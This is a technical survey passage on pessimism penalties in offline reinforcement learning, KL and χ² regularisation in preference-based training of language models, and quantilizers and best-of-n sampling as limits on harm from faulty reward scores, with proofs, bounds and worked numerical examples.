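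Let bᵢ be the penalty for action i and b* the penalty for the best action, and suppose that each action's true value lies within bᵢ of its estimate. The pessimistic rule chooses the action with the highest pessimistic score, so that score is at least as high as the best action's, which is at most 2b* below the best action's true value. The chosen action's true value is at least its pessimistic score, so the regret is at most 2b*, however uncertain the other estimates are. If A is the best action in the example, the pessimistic rule's regret is at most 0.27. For greedy choice, the limit is b* plus the penalty of the action it picks, which is 1.49 if it picks B.

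### When the log contains the best action

The worst case over all problems includes those in which the best action hardly appears in the log, and no method is reliable on them. Designers who use logs from doctors or skilled drivers usually expect the data to contain good behaviour, and they want a rule that exploits it. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) consider only problems in which the best action makes up at least a fraction 1/C* of the log, so at C* = 1 the log contains only the best action.

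Greedy choice can fail badly even when C* is close to 1. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the log has 490 trials of the best action and one trial of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1, in which case greedy choice takes an action with an expected reward of only 0.25. Under pessimism, with their penalty and δ = 0.05, the best action scores 0.42 and an action that gave 1 on its only trial scores −0.74.

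More data of the same kind may not help greedy choice. They prove that for any log size of 500 trials or more, there is a problem in which the best action supplies about 91% of the data and greedy choice still loses nearly 0.3 on average. The loss under pessimism, however, shrinks roughly as √(C*/N) for N trials, so pessimism is not redundant for a worst-case guarantee over this narrower set of problems. This doesn't contradict the tie that Xiao and colleagues proved, because their worst case allows the best action to be rare in the data, and pessimism also fails then.

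When C* is below 2, however, the best action accounts for more than half of the data, so the learner can copy the most common action and needs neither pessimism nor reward estimates. With C* = 1.1, the learner's expected loss is below 2 in 100,000 after 20 trials and keeps falling exponentially as trials are added. But if the best action accounts for less than half of the trials, copying can fail completely.

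A very large penalty turns pessimism into this copying rule, because differences in counts outweigh differences in reward. A penalty of zero makes the choice greedy. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty achieves the best rate at both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6, so a designer who doesn't know C* cannot choose the ideal penalty in advance.

The difficulty disappears in bandits with two or more contexts, such as different types of patient, where the best action may vary. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret of pessimism is then at most

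√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

where S is the number of contexts, and no method can improve on this in the worst case. With ten contexts and 1,000 trials, the expression is 0.01 at C* = 1 and 0.11 at C* = 2. The same rule thus learns quickly from expert data and more slowly from mixed data, and the designer needn't know which kind the log contains.

### Sequential decisions

Lucky samples do more harm when decisions are sequential, because overestimating a late state also makes the earlier choices that lead to it look good. Suppose a driver can stay on a main road worth 1, which the log covers 100 times, or turn onto a side road with ten exits. Each exit is truly worth 0, and the log contains one noisy trial of each. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. A greedy learner assigns that value to the side road and takes the turn.

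Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a method that stops this error from spreading. Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last of H steps:

1. For each state and action, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. After the last step, that value is zero.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a), chosen so that, with high probability, it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action.
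3. Limit the result to the range that the remaining rewards allow. Choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the value of the state.
4. Move one step earlier and repeat, using the recorded values for the next states.

In the example, with β set for eleven options and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a single trial is about 3.3. The value of the side road's best exit falls to about −1.7 on average, while the main road keeps a value of about 0.67, so the learner stays on the main road.

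Jin and colleagues divide the regret of any such method into three parts. The first, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, is the error in the value estimates along the best policy's path. The second is the error along the learned policy's own path, which they call spurious correlation because the same data produce the errors and determine the path. The third comes from failing to maximise the estimates, and it is at most zero if the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

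The penalty removes the spurious part. Each estimate is now below its true target, so the learned policy cannot benefit from an overestimate. What remains is

regret ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ(s, a) along the best policy's path.

If the states and actions are few enough to count, Γ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of times that state and action appear in the log. Only the counts on the best policy's path then matter, even though the learner doesn't know which path that is. Jin and colleagues prove this for logs collected in almost any way, including by people who changed their behaviour while collecting them, as long as the rewards and transitions come from the environment in which the policy will run. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, apart from factors that depend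 on the number of features and steps.

A penalty larger than necessary weakens the guarantee. Yin and colleagues describe a penalty that depends on how much outcomes vary in each state, so it is smaller where the environment is predictable. In a fully deterministic environment, it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action was tried. After 100 trials, that makes it about ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

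### Covering one policy or every policy

The general measure of how well a log covers a policy p is Cᵖ. Rashidinejad and colleagues define it by dividing how often the policy meets each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the log, then taking the largest ratio. If the policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 5% of the log, Cᵖ is at least 4. Single-policy coverage requires Cᵖ to be finite for one good policy, usually the best one, whose Cᵖ is written C*. All-policy coverage requires one finite upper bound on Cᵖ that holds for every policy the learner might consider.

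All-policy coverage is a much stronger requirement. Suppose a task has ten yes-or-no decisions, and every sequence of answers leads to a different state. The task has 1,024 possible endings, and for each one, some policy always reaches it. At least one of these endings makes up no more than 1/1,024 of the endings in the log, so the all-policy coefficient is at least 1,024 however anyone collects the data. But if half of the logged episodes follow a best policy, C* is at most 2.

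Greedy and pessimistic learners need different data because their regret depends on different errors. A greedy learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Its regret is at most the sum of its estimation errors for the best policy and the policy it picked. It might pick any policy, and those with the worst coverage are the most likely to be badly overestimated, so a guarantee needs data on every policy. A pessimistic learner rejects poorly covered policies unless their estimated values stay high after a large penalty. Its guarantee depends only on the error for the best policy, so data on that policy are enough.

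Yin and colleagues give the matching rates for problems with a finite number of states. Let n be the number of logged episodes, and let d_min be the lowest frequency with which the log contains any state and action that some policy can reach. With coverage of everything, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

√(H³/(n · d_min)),

and a learner that simply maximises the plain estimates achieves it. In this setting pessimism is redundant for the worst-case rate. With coverage of a single best policy, the best achievable order is √(H³SC*/n), and refined pessimistic methods achieve it.

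A single rarely logged action can weaken the greedy learner's guarantee. If it lowers d_min from one in a thousand to one in a million, the learner needs a thousand times as many episodes for the same bound. The pessimistic bound doesn't change unless the best policy uses that action. Logs that mix many kinds of behaviour usually come closer to full coverage than logs of one expert, so diverse datasets are a natural place to test whether the pessimism penalty still helps. A KL penalty also changes the coverage requirement, because it keeps the learned policy close to the reference policy.

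A pessimistic learner can also use a log that lacks the best policy. For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that such a learner does nearly as well as any action the log covers well. This is useful to a hospital that wants to avoid doing worse than it does now, because its records contain many examples of its usual treatment. A pessimistic learner should therefore choose a treatment that is at least nearly as good. A greedy learner offers no such assurance if the records also contain a few lucky trials of other treatments.

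If the best policy relies on an action that the log never contains, C* is infinite, and Steier concludes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. A pessimism penalty will usually keep the system close to familiar behaviour in that case, but it can't replace the missing evidence, so the system won't find the better policy.

### When the best action leads by a clear margin

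Worst-case bounds for greedy methods usually shrink as 1/√n in the sample size n, even when coverage is good, but in practice these methods often learn much faster. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) explains this by the margin, the difference in true value between the best action in a state and the best of the inferior ones.

Suppose one of two actions is better by 0.2, and the log has n trials of each with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Greedy choice picks the worse action only if the error in the estimated difference exceeds 0.2. With 100 trials of each, this happens 7.9% of the time, so the average loss is 0.016. With 400 trials the loss is 0.0005, and with 900 it is about 0.000002, even though the estimates are only three times as accurate as with 100.

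When there are many states, some have smaller margins than others. Hu and colleagues assume that, under every policy the learner might produce, the probability of meeting a state with a positive margin of at most x is no more than

(x/x₀)^a,

where x₀ is a constant and a larger exponent a means fewer close decisions. If the estimates are within about ε of the truth, a greedy learner errs mainly in states whose margins are of order ε or less. Such states come up with a probability of order ε^a, and each mistake costs about ε. The regret is therefore of order ε^(1+a). With ε shrinking as 1/√n, it falls as n^(−(1+a)/2).

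Under mild conditions, problems with continuous states and linear values have a = 1, which gives a rate of 1/n. With finitely many states there is a smallest positive margin, and the regret eventually falls exponentially, though this may take a long time to begin if that margin is tiny. Hu and colleagues checked the 1/n rate in a simulation with two-dimensional states, two actions and a log of uniformly random choices. Across logs of 64 to 512 transitions, the regret of a greedy method fell roughly as n^(−0.96).

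A clear margin speeds up greedy learning only where the estimates are good. Hu and colleagues assume accurate estimates for every state and action, and their results for linear methods require the log to cover all the features. In the example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action leads by a wide margin of 0.25, but greedy choice still fails because the log has only one trial of each of the other actions. When coverage is broad and the margin is clear, greedy learning is so fast that a penalty can improve it very little.

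### Choosing an action and predicting its value

Even when good data coverage makes the penalty unnecessary for choosing an action, the optimizer's curse still inflates the estimated value of the chosen action. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) study a remedy that uses deliberately low estimates and, unlike shrinkage, needs no prior.

Li and colleagues ask how pessimistic estimates of a policy's value must be. Their method considers every model of the environment within a distance ρ of the logged data and reports the lowest average reward that the policy earns under any of them. The probability that the true value is lower than the reported one shrinks roughly as e^(−ρT), where T is the length of the log. They prove that, in the limit of long logs, no estimator with the same protection against overestimation is less conservative. Calculating the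 estimate exactly is generally intractable, so they use approximate algorithms.

### When the penalty contradicts a symmetry

The proofs so far concern situations like those in the log. A robot may also have to act in new situations, where a strong penalty is often thought to hinder it. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of the penalties matters more than their size.

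The main example is a robot arm with two joints that must bring its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, a quarter-turn apart, but in testing it can sit anywhere on it. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so the true values are the same at every rotation. A pessimistic value function respects this symmetry if it also assigns the same values to rotated versions of a state, even if it penalises some actions much more than others.

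Weltevrede and colleagues state that a network trained on symmetric pessimistic values will, with high probability, choose optimally in the new positions, no matter how large the penalties are. They also describe problems in which values with much smaller penalties fail because they break the symmetry. In one, an agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. The first ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other two do nothing. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the idle actions are worth 0.9 everywhere.

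Suppose the training values lower neither idle action at the first of four training points, one of them at the second, both at the third and the other one at the fourth, each time by η. The useful action still has the highest value at all four points. But the values now appear to rotate as the agent moves around the circle, and a network that learns this pattern continues it in between. Halfway between the first two points, it gives one idle action a value of about 0.9 + 0.21η. Once η exceeds roughly 0.5, that is more than 1, and the agent idles forever. (The proof needs a somewhat larger η, to allow for the network's own error.)

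The theorem for symmetric values has demanding assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide.
- It learns to reproduce pessimistic values that the designer supplies, so the result doesn't cover the process of learning those values from a log.
- The supplied values already pick an optimal action in every training state, and by a sufficiently large gap.
- The training states contain part of the symmetry, such as the quarter-turns, and the true values obey all of it.

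The claim about penalties of any size also rests on a doubtful step. The proof uses the magnitude of the true values as an upper limit on the magnitude of the pessimistic values, on the grounds that pessimistic values are lower. But a lower value can have a larger magnitude, as −10 does compared with 1. As written, the argument covers only penalties up to about twice the largest true value. The comparison with arbitrarily stronger symmetric penalties has the same gap.

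Experiments on the robot arm with ordinary, finite networks do support the broader claim. Weltevrede and colleagues trained 50 networks for each setting and measured the average return in new positions, where the best possible is about 1:

| Largest penalty | Symmetric values | Asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

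Strong symmetric pessimism helped in this task. At the largest asymmetric penalty, performance in the training positions also dropped, to 0.51, so poor generalisation explains only part of that last result.

The usual penalties depend on counts, so they reproduce any asymmetry in the log. If a robot has practised mostly on one side of the circle, they penalise equivalent movements on the other side more. Removing the penalty would also remove the protection against estimates that are high by chance. Weltevrede and colleagues instead trained the policy to give the same output for rotated versions of an observation. They used logs from a single shoulder position and a standard offline method that remained conservative. On logs of poor behaviour, the average return in new positions rose from 0.32 to 0.85. The designer has to know the symmetry beforehand, and Weltevrede and colleagues tested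 the approach only on this task.

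## Proofs about objectives tied to a reference policy

A KL penalty limits how far a lucky sample can shift the policy. In the two-action example above, the log holds 400 trials of action A, averaging 0.60, and 4 trials of action B, averaging 0.75. A greedy policy always picks B. Suppose instead that the system maximises expected reward minus KL/η, using the plain averages, and that the reference policy picks A and B in the same proportions as the log. At η = 5, the probability of B rises only from 1.0% to 2.1%.

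The table shows what each approach loses on the whole penalised objective when A is truly worth 0.60. The pessimistic version subtracts the penalties from the earlier example before applying the same formula.

| η | Chance of B, plain averages | Loss of plain averages if B is worth 0.45 | Loss of pessimism if B is worth 0.45 | Loss of pessimism if B is worth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
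| 5 | 2.1% | 0.0030 | 0.0009 | 0.0041 |
| 50 | 95% | 0.225 | below 0.0001 | 0.059 |

If B is worth 0.75, the plain averages are exactly right, so using them loses nothing. At η = 1 pessimism does worse in both cases, because it gives B less than the small share it would get under the best policy. At η = 5 the choice between pessimism and plain averages hardly matters. At η = 50 the KL penalty is too weak to constrain the system, and pessimism prevents a large loss.

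### Why plain estimates can be enough

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has a simple form:

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(η · r(a)) / Z,

where r(a) is the reward of response a and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both exp(η · r(a)) and Z lie between 1 and e^η. It follows that

e^(−η) ≤ π(a)/π₀(a) ≤ e^η.

This holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, even a badly mistaken one, so the designer knows before seeing any data that the best policy and every policy the estimates could lead to are within a factor of e^η of the reference policy. Without the KL penalty, there is no such limit.

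Wu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for plain estimates. Their argument has three steps:

1. The loss from using an estimated reward is at most η times the average squared error of the estimate. The average is over the responses of an intermediate policy, one that would be best for some reward between the estimated and the true one.
2. The intermediate policy also stays within a factor of e^η of the reference policy. Its average squared error is therefore at most e^η times the average under the reference policy.
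3. If the log covers what the reference policy does, the average squared error under that policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of logged comparisons.

Errors are squared here for the same reason as in plug-in control. The second step removes the need for pessimism because every policy the learner might pick is close enough to the reference policy that data on the reference policy is sufficient. An ordinary greedy learner would need data on every policy it might pick.

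Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of human comparisons, people prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the reward. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences between rewards, but these are enough to find the best policy, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

The learner needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to get within ε of the best penalised value, whereas learning without a KL penalty generally needs on the order of 1/ε². Cutting the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred times. Pessimistic methods had already achieved order 1/ε under the Bradley–Terry model, but they require confidence bounds that often take a lot of computation for large models, so removing the bounds saves work even if it improves nothing else.

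### Learning while collecting data

The same bound also sets a lower limit, which helps a system that gathers new comparisons as it learns. In each round, the method of Wu and colleagues draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, collects a judgment of which is better, and refits the reward model. It adds no bonus for trying uncertain responses and doesn't need one, because every policy within the bound produces each response at least e^(−η) times as often as the reference policy does.

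The total regret over T rounds grows as log T, whereas the usual rate without a KL penalty is √T. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, log T grows by half and √T grows tenfold.

Wu and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with six actions, five-dimensional contexts and η = 1, repeated five times. They compared plain estimates with several degrees of optimism. Regret grew at about the same rate in every case but ended slightly lower with optimism, which is consistent with the larger constants in the greedy bounds. The simulation covers only learning with new data, so it does not directly test whether pessimism helps with a fixed log.

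The proofs also extend to preferences that no reward function can represent, for example when people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The objective then becomes a game between two policies, each optimized to produce responses people prefer over the other's, subject to a KL penalty. At equilibrium, the policy has the same exponential form as before, but the reward is replaced by the probability that a response is preferred to the other policy's. Wu and colleagues obtain order 1/ε here too, whereas earlier work using pessimism obtained order 1/ε².

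Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove a similar result for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They fit the payoffs by least squares, compute the equilibrium of the fitted game, and reach an error of order 1/n without pessimism. The log must cover the equilibrium and everything either player could do while the other sticks to it. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) extends the approach to games in which both players can gain.

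These comparisons do not show that pessimism slows learning. They compare a new upper bound for plain estimates with an older upper bound for pessimism, which may have been loose. In the single-player problem, a sharper analysis of pessimism later gave the fast rate as well.

### The price of a weak KL penalty

The bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with η. For a fixed log and the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues require is

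6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and C measures how well the log covers the reference policy. If the reference policy produced the log, C is 1. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives:

| η | Comparisons required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 180,000 |
| 3 | 2 million |
| 5 | 180 million |

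For general preferences the corresponding formula has a term in e^(8η) and already requires about 9.5 million comparisons at η = 1.

Even the first row guarantees only a small improvement over the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's loss relative to the best penalised value is at most η/8. At η = 1, the 12,000 comparisons therefore lower the guaranteed maximum loss from 0.125 to 0.1. At η = 0.8, a designer could guarantee 0.1 without any data by leaving the system unchanged. A strong KL penalty makes pessimism redundant partly because it leaves little to gain or lose.

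Some of the growth with η comes from the proof. Only one response in each comparison follows the intermediate policy, while the other follows the reference policy, so the proof could use a factor of e^η instead of e^(2η). *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists the greedy bound with a factor of η · e^η. The proof also uses a factor that is too small. It converts squared errors in preference probabilities into squared errors in rewards with a factor of 2e, but the slope it relies on justifies only (2e)². Correcting this raises the requirement about fourfold. With both changes, the formula gives just under 20,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 5 million at η = 5.

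Wu and colleagues leave open whether plain estimates need an exponential factor. A simple case shows that they do. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally good, the reference policy gives B once in 20,000 times, and the log holds 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 responses. There is a 37% chance that B appears exactly once, and it then wins its comparison half the time. When it wins, the best fit to the log gives B the largest advantage the model allows, which is 1.

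At η = 1, this mistake raises B's probability to about 1 in 7,000, and the loss is 0.00005. At η = 10, B's probability rises to 52% and the loss is 0.45. All of that loss comes from leaving the reference policy for no benefit, since B is no worse than the alternative. If B were worse, the reward would fall too. For a log of any size m, some response is rare enough to appear about once, and once m exceeds e^η the average loss in such cases is of order e^η/m. So in the worst case, plain estimates need at least order e^η/ε comparisons. A pessimistic learner would heavily penalise a response tried only once and lose almost nothing.

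### What pessimism adds to a KL penalty

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study both restraints together. They subtract an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward, then apply the usual exponential formula. Their proof begins with the same inequality Wu and colleagues use, in which the loss depends on squared errors under an intermediate policy.

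Pessimism gets rid of the intermediate policy. If every estimate is too low, moving from the true rewards towards the estimates shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error therefore falls along the way, and it is highest at the start, under the best policy. The log then only has to cover the best policy, and the number of samples needed is of order

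η · D² · log N / ε,

where D² measures how well the log covers that policy.

This formula has no explicit exponential factor, but its coverage term can be exponential in η. Let C* be the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. The ratio bound allows C* to be as large as e^η, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a requirement proportional to C* in the worst case. Suppose one response is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and η = 5. Then C* is just under 2 if the reference policy gives the good response half the time, and 60 if it does so 1% of the time.

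Plain estimates are also safe in the first of these cases if the other half of the probability belongs to a single response, because no policy can more than double a probability of one half. Pessimism has an advantage when the log contains rare responses that the best policy doesn't need but that a lucky comparison could make look better than they are. Language models can produce an enormous number of such responses, so the exponential factor matters more for them than for a choice among six actions.

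How weak a KL penalty can become before it stops helping depends on the amount of data. For bandits with S contexts and A actions, Ji and colleagues prove that the pessimistic method has a loss of at most about

- η · S · A · C*/n if η is below √(n/(S · A · C*)),
- √(S · A · C*/n) if η is above it.

They also prove that no method can do better in either range, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose S · A · C* is 100 and the log contains 10,000 trials, which puts the threshold at η = 10. At η = 1, the loss is of order 0.01. At η = 10 and above, it is of order 0.1, and the problem is statistically as hard as one with no KL penalty. With a million trials, the threshold rises to η = 100.

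So the penalty set by a given η can count as weak with a small log and strong with a large one. With pessimism, there is a guarantee on both sides of the threshold. For plain estimates, Ji and colleagues list a result only for strong penalties, and they attribute the exponentially worse dependence on η to the lack of pessimism.

### Other ways of measuring distance from the reference

The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures that average some function f of the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) over the reference policy. KL uses f(x) = x log x, whose curvature falls as the ratio grows, while the χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, whose curvature is constant. χ² therefore penalizes large departures from the reference policy far more than KL does. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a χ² divergence of 49.5.

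Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any f whose curvature is at least some α > 0, plain least-squares estimates need only order η · log N/(α · ε) samples. The estimates need no pessimism, and the logged data don't have to cover the best policy. The proof bounds the loss directly by the squared error under the reference policy, which produced the data, so no conversion factor such as e^η arises.

The formula for the best policy shows why. Under χ² it is

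π(a) = π₀(a) · max(0, 1 + η · (r(a) − c)),

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a response rises in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially, and its ratio to the reference is at most 1 + η. At η = 5 that is 6, compared with 148 under KL.

The χ² objective has a weaker data requirement, but its best policy can improve much less on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the only good response 1% of the time, the best KL-penalised policy at η = 5 gives it 60% of the time, while the best χ²-penalised policy gives it 6% of the time. The χ² objective needs no coverage of unfamiliar behaviour because it hardly rewards such behaviour. Pessimism is redundant here only because the more conservative χ² penalty replaces it.

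Zhao and colleagues' simulations agree with their theory. In problems with linear rewards and three different logs, poorer coverage raised the loss under KL at every sample size, but under χ² the three losses were nearly equal once the samples were large. In a task built from images of handwritten digits, they compared a uniform reference policy with one that put half its probability on a single action. The difference between the two eventually vanished under both penalties, but much sooner under χ².

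Reversing the order of the two policies inside the KL divergence has the opposite effect. The usual penalty, often called reverse KL, discourages responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Forward KL, or KL(π₀ ‖ π), mainly discourages dropping responses that the reference policy does give. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, show that its best policy is

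π(a) = π₀(a) / (η · (λ − r(a))),

where λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. This puts no limit of e^η on the ratio. Suppose a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times looks perfect after one lucky trial, with an estimated reward of 1, and everything else has an estimate of 0. At η = 5, reverse KL raises the response's probability to 0.015%, and forward KL raises it to about 80%.

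The argument for plain estimates therefore doesn't carry over to forward KL. The 2026 paper achieves order 1/ε under forward KL with pessimism and coverage of the best policy. Its proof uses the fact that pessimistic estimates are too low to turn errors into squared errors. For a designer who has chosen forward KL, pessimism therefore contributes something to the guarantee that the penalty doesn't.

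### Judging the policy by its reward alone

All of these guarantees treat distance from the reference policy as bad in itself. But many designers want a high reward and add the KL penalty only to get it safely, so they would judge the result by the reward alone.

That change of measure undermines much of the case for plain estimates. To get a high reward, the designer has to let the policy move away from the reference policy. If the only good response has a reference probability of 1%, the system gives it 90% of the time only when η reaches about 6.8. At that value, with the same settings as before, Wu and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of roughly 9 billion comparisons.

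Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure performance by the unpenalised reward and conclude that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that it uses the χ² divergence. They prove that χPO learns well if the log covers one good policy. Pessimistic methods in offline RL meet the same standard.

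The χ² divergence acts as a form of pessimism because it closely tracks statistical uncertainty. When a designer reweights logged responses to estimate the value of a new policy, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to one plus the χ² divergence (without the factor of one half above). If the new policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, one plus the χ² divergence is a million, while the KL divergence is only 13.8.

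Wu and colleagues show that pessimism adds little when the KL cost is part of the goal and η is small. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty alone doesn't give enough protection, because their goal is reward without the KL cost. The result that χ² needs no coverage also counts the χ² cost as part of the goal. When the goal is reward alone, even a χ² method needs a log that contains good behaviour.

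Plain estimates look better under a different measure. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, ignores the random policy and considers only whether the response with the highest estimated reward is truly the best. On this measure, the total loss of a greedy learner that collects its own data stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With a fixed log from the reference policy, the number of comparisons needed is of order log(1/ε).

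The main assumption is that, under every reward function in the learner's class, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. A learner whose estimates are accurate enough then makes no mistakes, like greedy learners in the offline problems with clear margins. The top-ranked response can be correct long before the probabilities of all the other responses are accurate.

Kang tested this on Wu and colleagues' simulated problem, after searching for an instance in which the best action always led by at least 0.2. The loss from the top-ranked action was close to zero well before round 100 at η = 1, 2 and 3. For fixed logs of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fit the decline in loss better than a 1/n curve did (R² of 0.88 versus 0.66 on a logarithmic scale).

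The KL penalty plays no part in the fixed-log result, because the log comes from the reference policy whatever η is, and η doesn't affect which response ranks highest. The protection comes from the margin and from coverage, which was ideal in the simulation because the reference policy chose evenly among six actions. If the reference policy gives the best response one time in a million, a margin is of little use until the log contains that response. The bound accounts for this with a constant in its exponent that can be extremely small.

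### When the reward model is wrong

The guarantees for plain estimates assume that the learner's class of models contains the true one, in which case more data removes the error in the estimates. If no model in the class fits people's preferences, some error remains however many comparisons the designer collects. The inequality behind the proof still applies, but its bound on the loss no longer shrinks to zero. With an average squared error of 0.01 under the reference policy, the bound is η · e^η · 0.01, which is 0.03 at η = 1. At η = 5 it is 7.4, more than the largest possible loss.

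People's judgements may also differ from what the designer wants. If they consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn that preference accurately. Pessimism does not fix either problem. The finding that pessimism is redundant beside a strong KL penalty concerns errors from limited data, so it does not establish whether a designer needs other safeguards against a faulty reward.

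The KL penalty itself offers some protection, because the ratio bound holds for any score between 0 and 1, even if the score is wrong. If the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million times, the trained policy gives it at most 2.7 times in a million at η = 1 and at most 148 times in a million at η = 5. At η = 14, the bound is so loose that the trained policy could give it every time. The bound doesn't apply if the designer drops the penalty or if scores have no upper limit. The second case becomes important when errors in the score are heavy-tailed.

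## Proofs about quantilizers and the size of reward errors

A KL penalty limits how far a faulty score can shift a policy, but only if the scores have an upper limit. A quantilizer doesn't need this limit because it uses scores only to rank actions. An absurdly high score puts an action in the top fraction but gives it no further advantage. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, proved in 2016 that a quantilizer limits the expected harm however wrong the score is.

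### The bound on expected cost

Suppose every action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or more and which the estimated value leaves out. Let D(a) be the action's probability under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. By definition, Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q.

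If D has an expected cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand under D and at most one in ten under the quantilizer. It reaches one in ten only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If the cost is unrelated to the ranking, the chance stays at one in a thousand.

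The designer doesn't have to describe the cost, so the bound covers plans that nobody anticipated. For example, a system that settles for any good-enough plan might build a maximiser and leave the job to it. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under D. If a trusted person would delegate one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000.

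A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory essay, worried that a system could generate thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan until they filled the top fraction. This wouldn't work if D came from a separate model of what trusted people do. The variations' total probability under D would then not depend on how many the system generated, and the quantilizer could raise that probability by a factor of at most 1/q.

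### Why the top-scoring actions stay in

Suppose the designer knows nothing about the cost function and wants the expected cost to be at most 1/q times that of D, whatever that function is. Then no rule can give any action a probability above D(a)/q, because it would break the limit if that action carried all the cost. A rule gets the highest estimated value within this cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This rule is the quantilizer, so it is optimal among rules with this guarantee.

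The same argument explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. If D spreads its probability evenly over a thousand plans, a rule that always picks the same plan multiplies that plan's probability by a thousand, even if the plan is ordinary. Carey raises this objection to systems that choose the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. The worst-case loss of these systems has no limit when the possible actions form a continuum.

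The commenter who worried about trivial variations also suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile, because scores and true values tend to diverge at the extremes. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that band averages 0.90 and the top tenth averages 0.95. Both rules multiply the probabilities of the actions they keep by ten, so they have the same worst-case bound, and choosing the lower band lowers the average score without improving the bound. The theorem is meant for designers who don't know where the errors lie, and one who knows they lie at the very top should exclude that range.

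### Best-of-n sampling

Language-model developers often use best-of-n sampling, a simpler method with nearly the same guarantee. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. The system can choose a response a only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n · D(a). The expected cost is therefore at most n times that of the reference policy, so best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

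If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 averages 0.91 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95. A developer can build the quantilizer by estimating the cut-off score from a sample and then drawing responses until one exceeds it, which takes 1/q draws on average.

A KL penalty also caps these ratios when scores are bounded. With the same evenly spread scores and η = 2.3, no response becomes more than 2.6 times as likely as before, and the average score is 0.68. A quantilizer with that cap would average 0.80, the highest average possible under the cap. But the KL-penalised policy has the highest average score of any policy with the same KL divergence.

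### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

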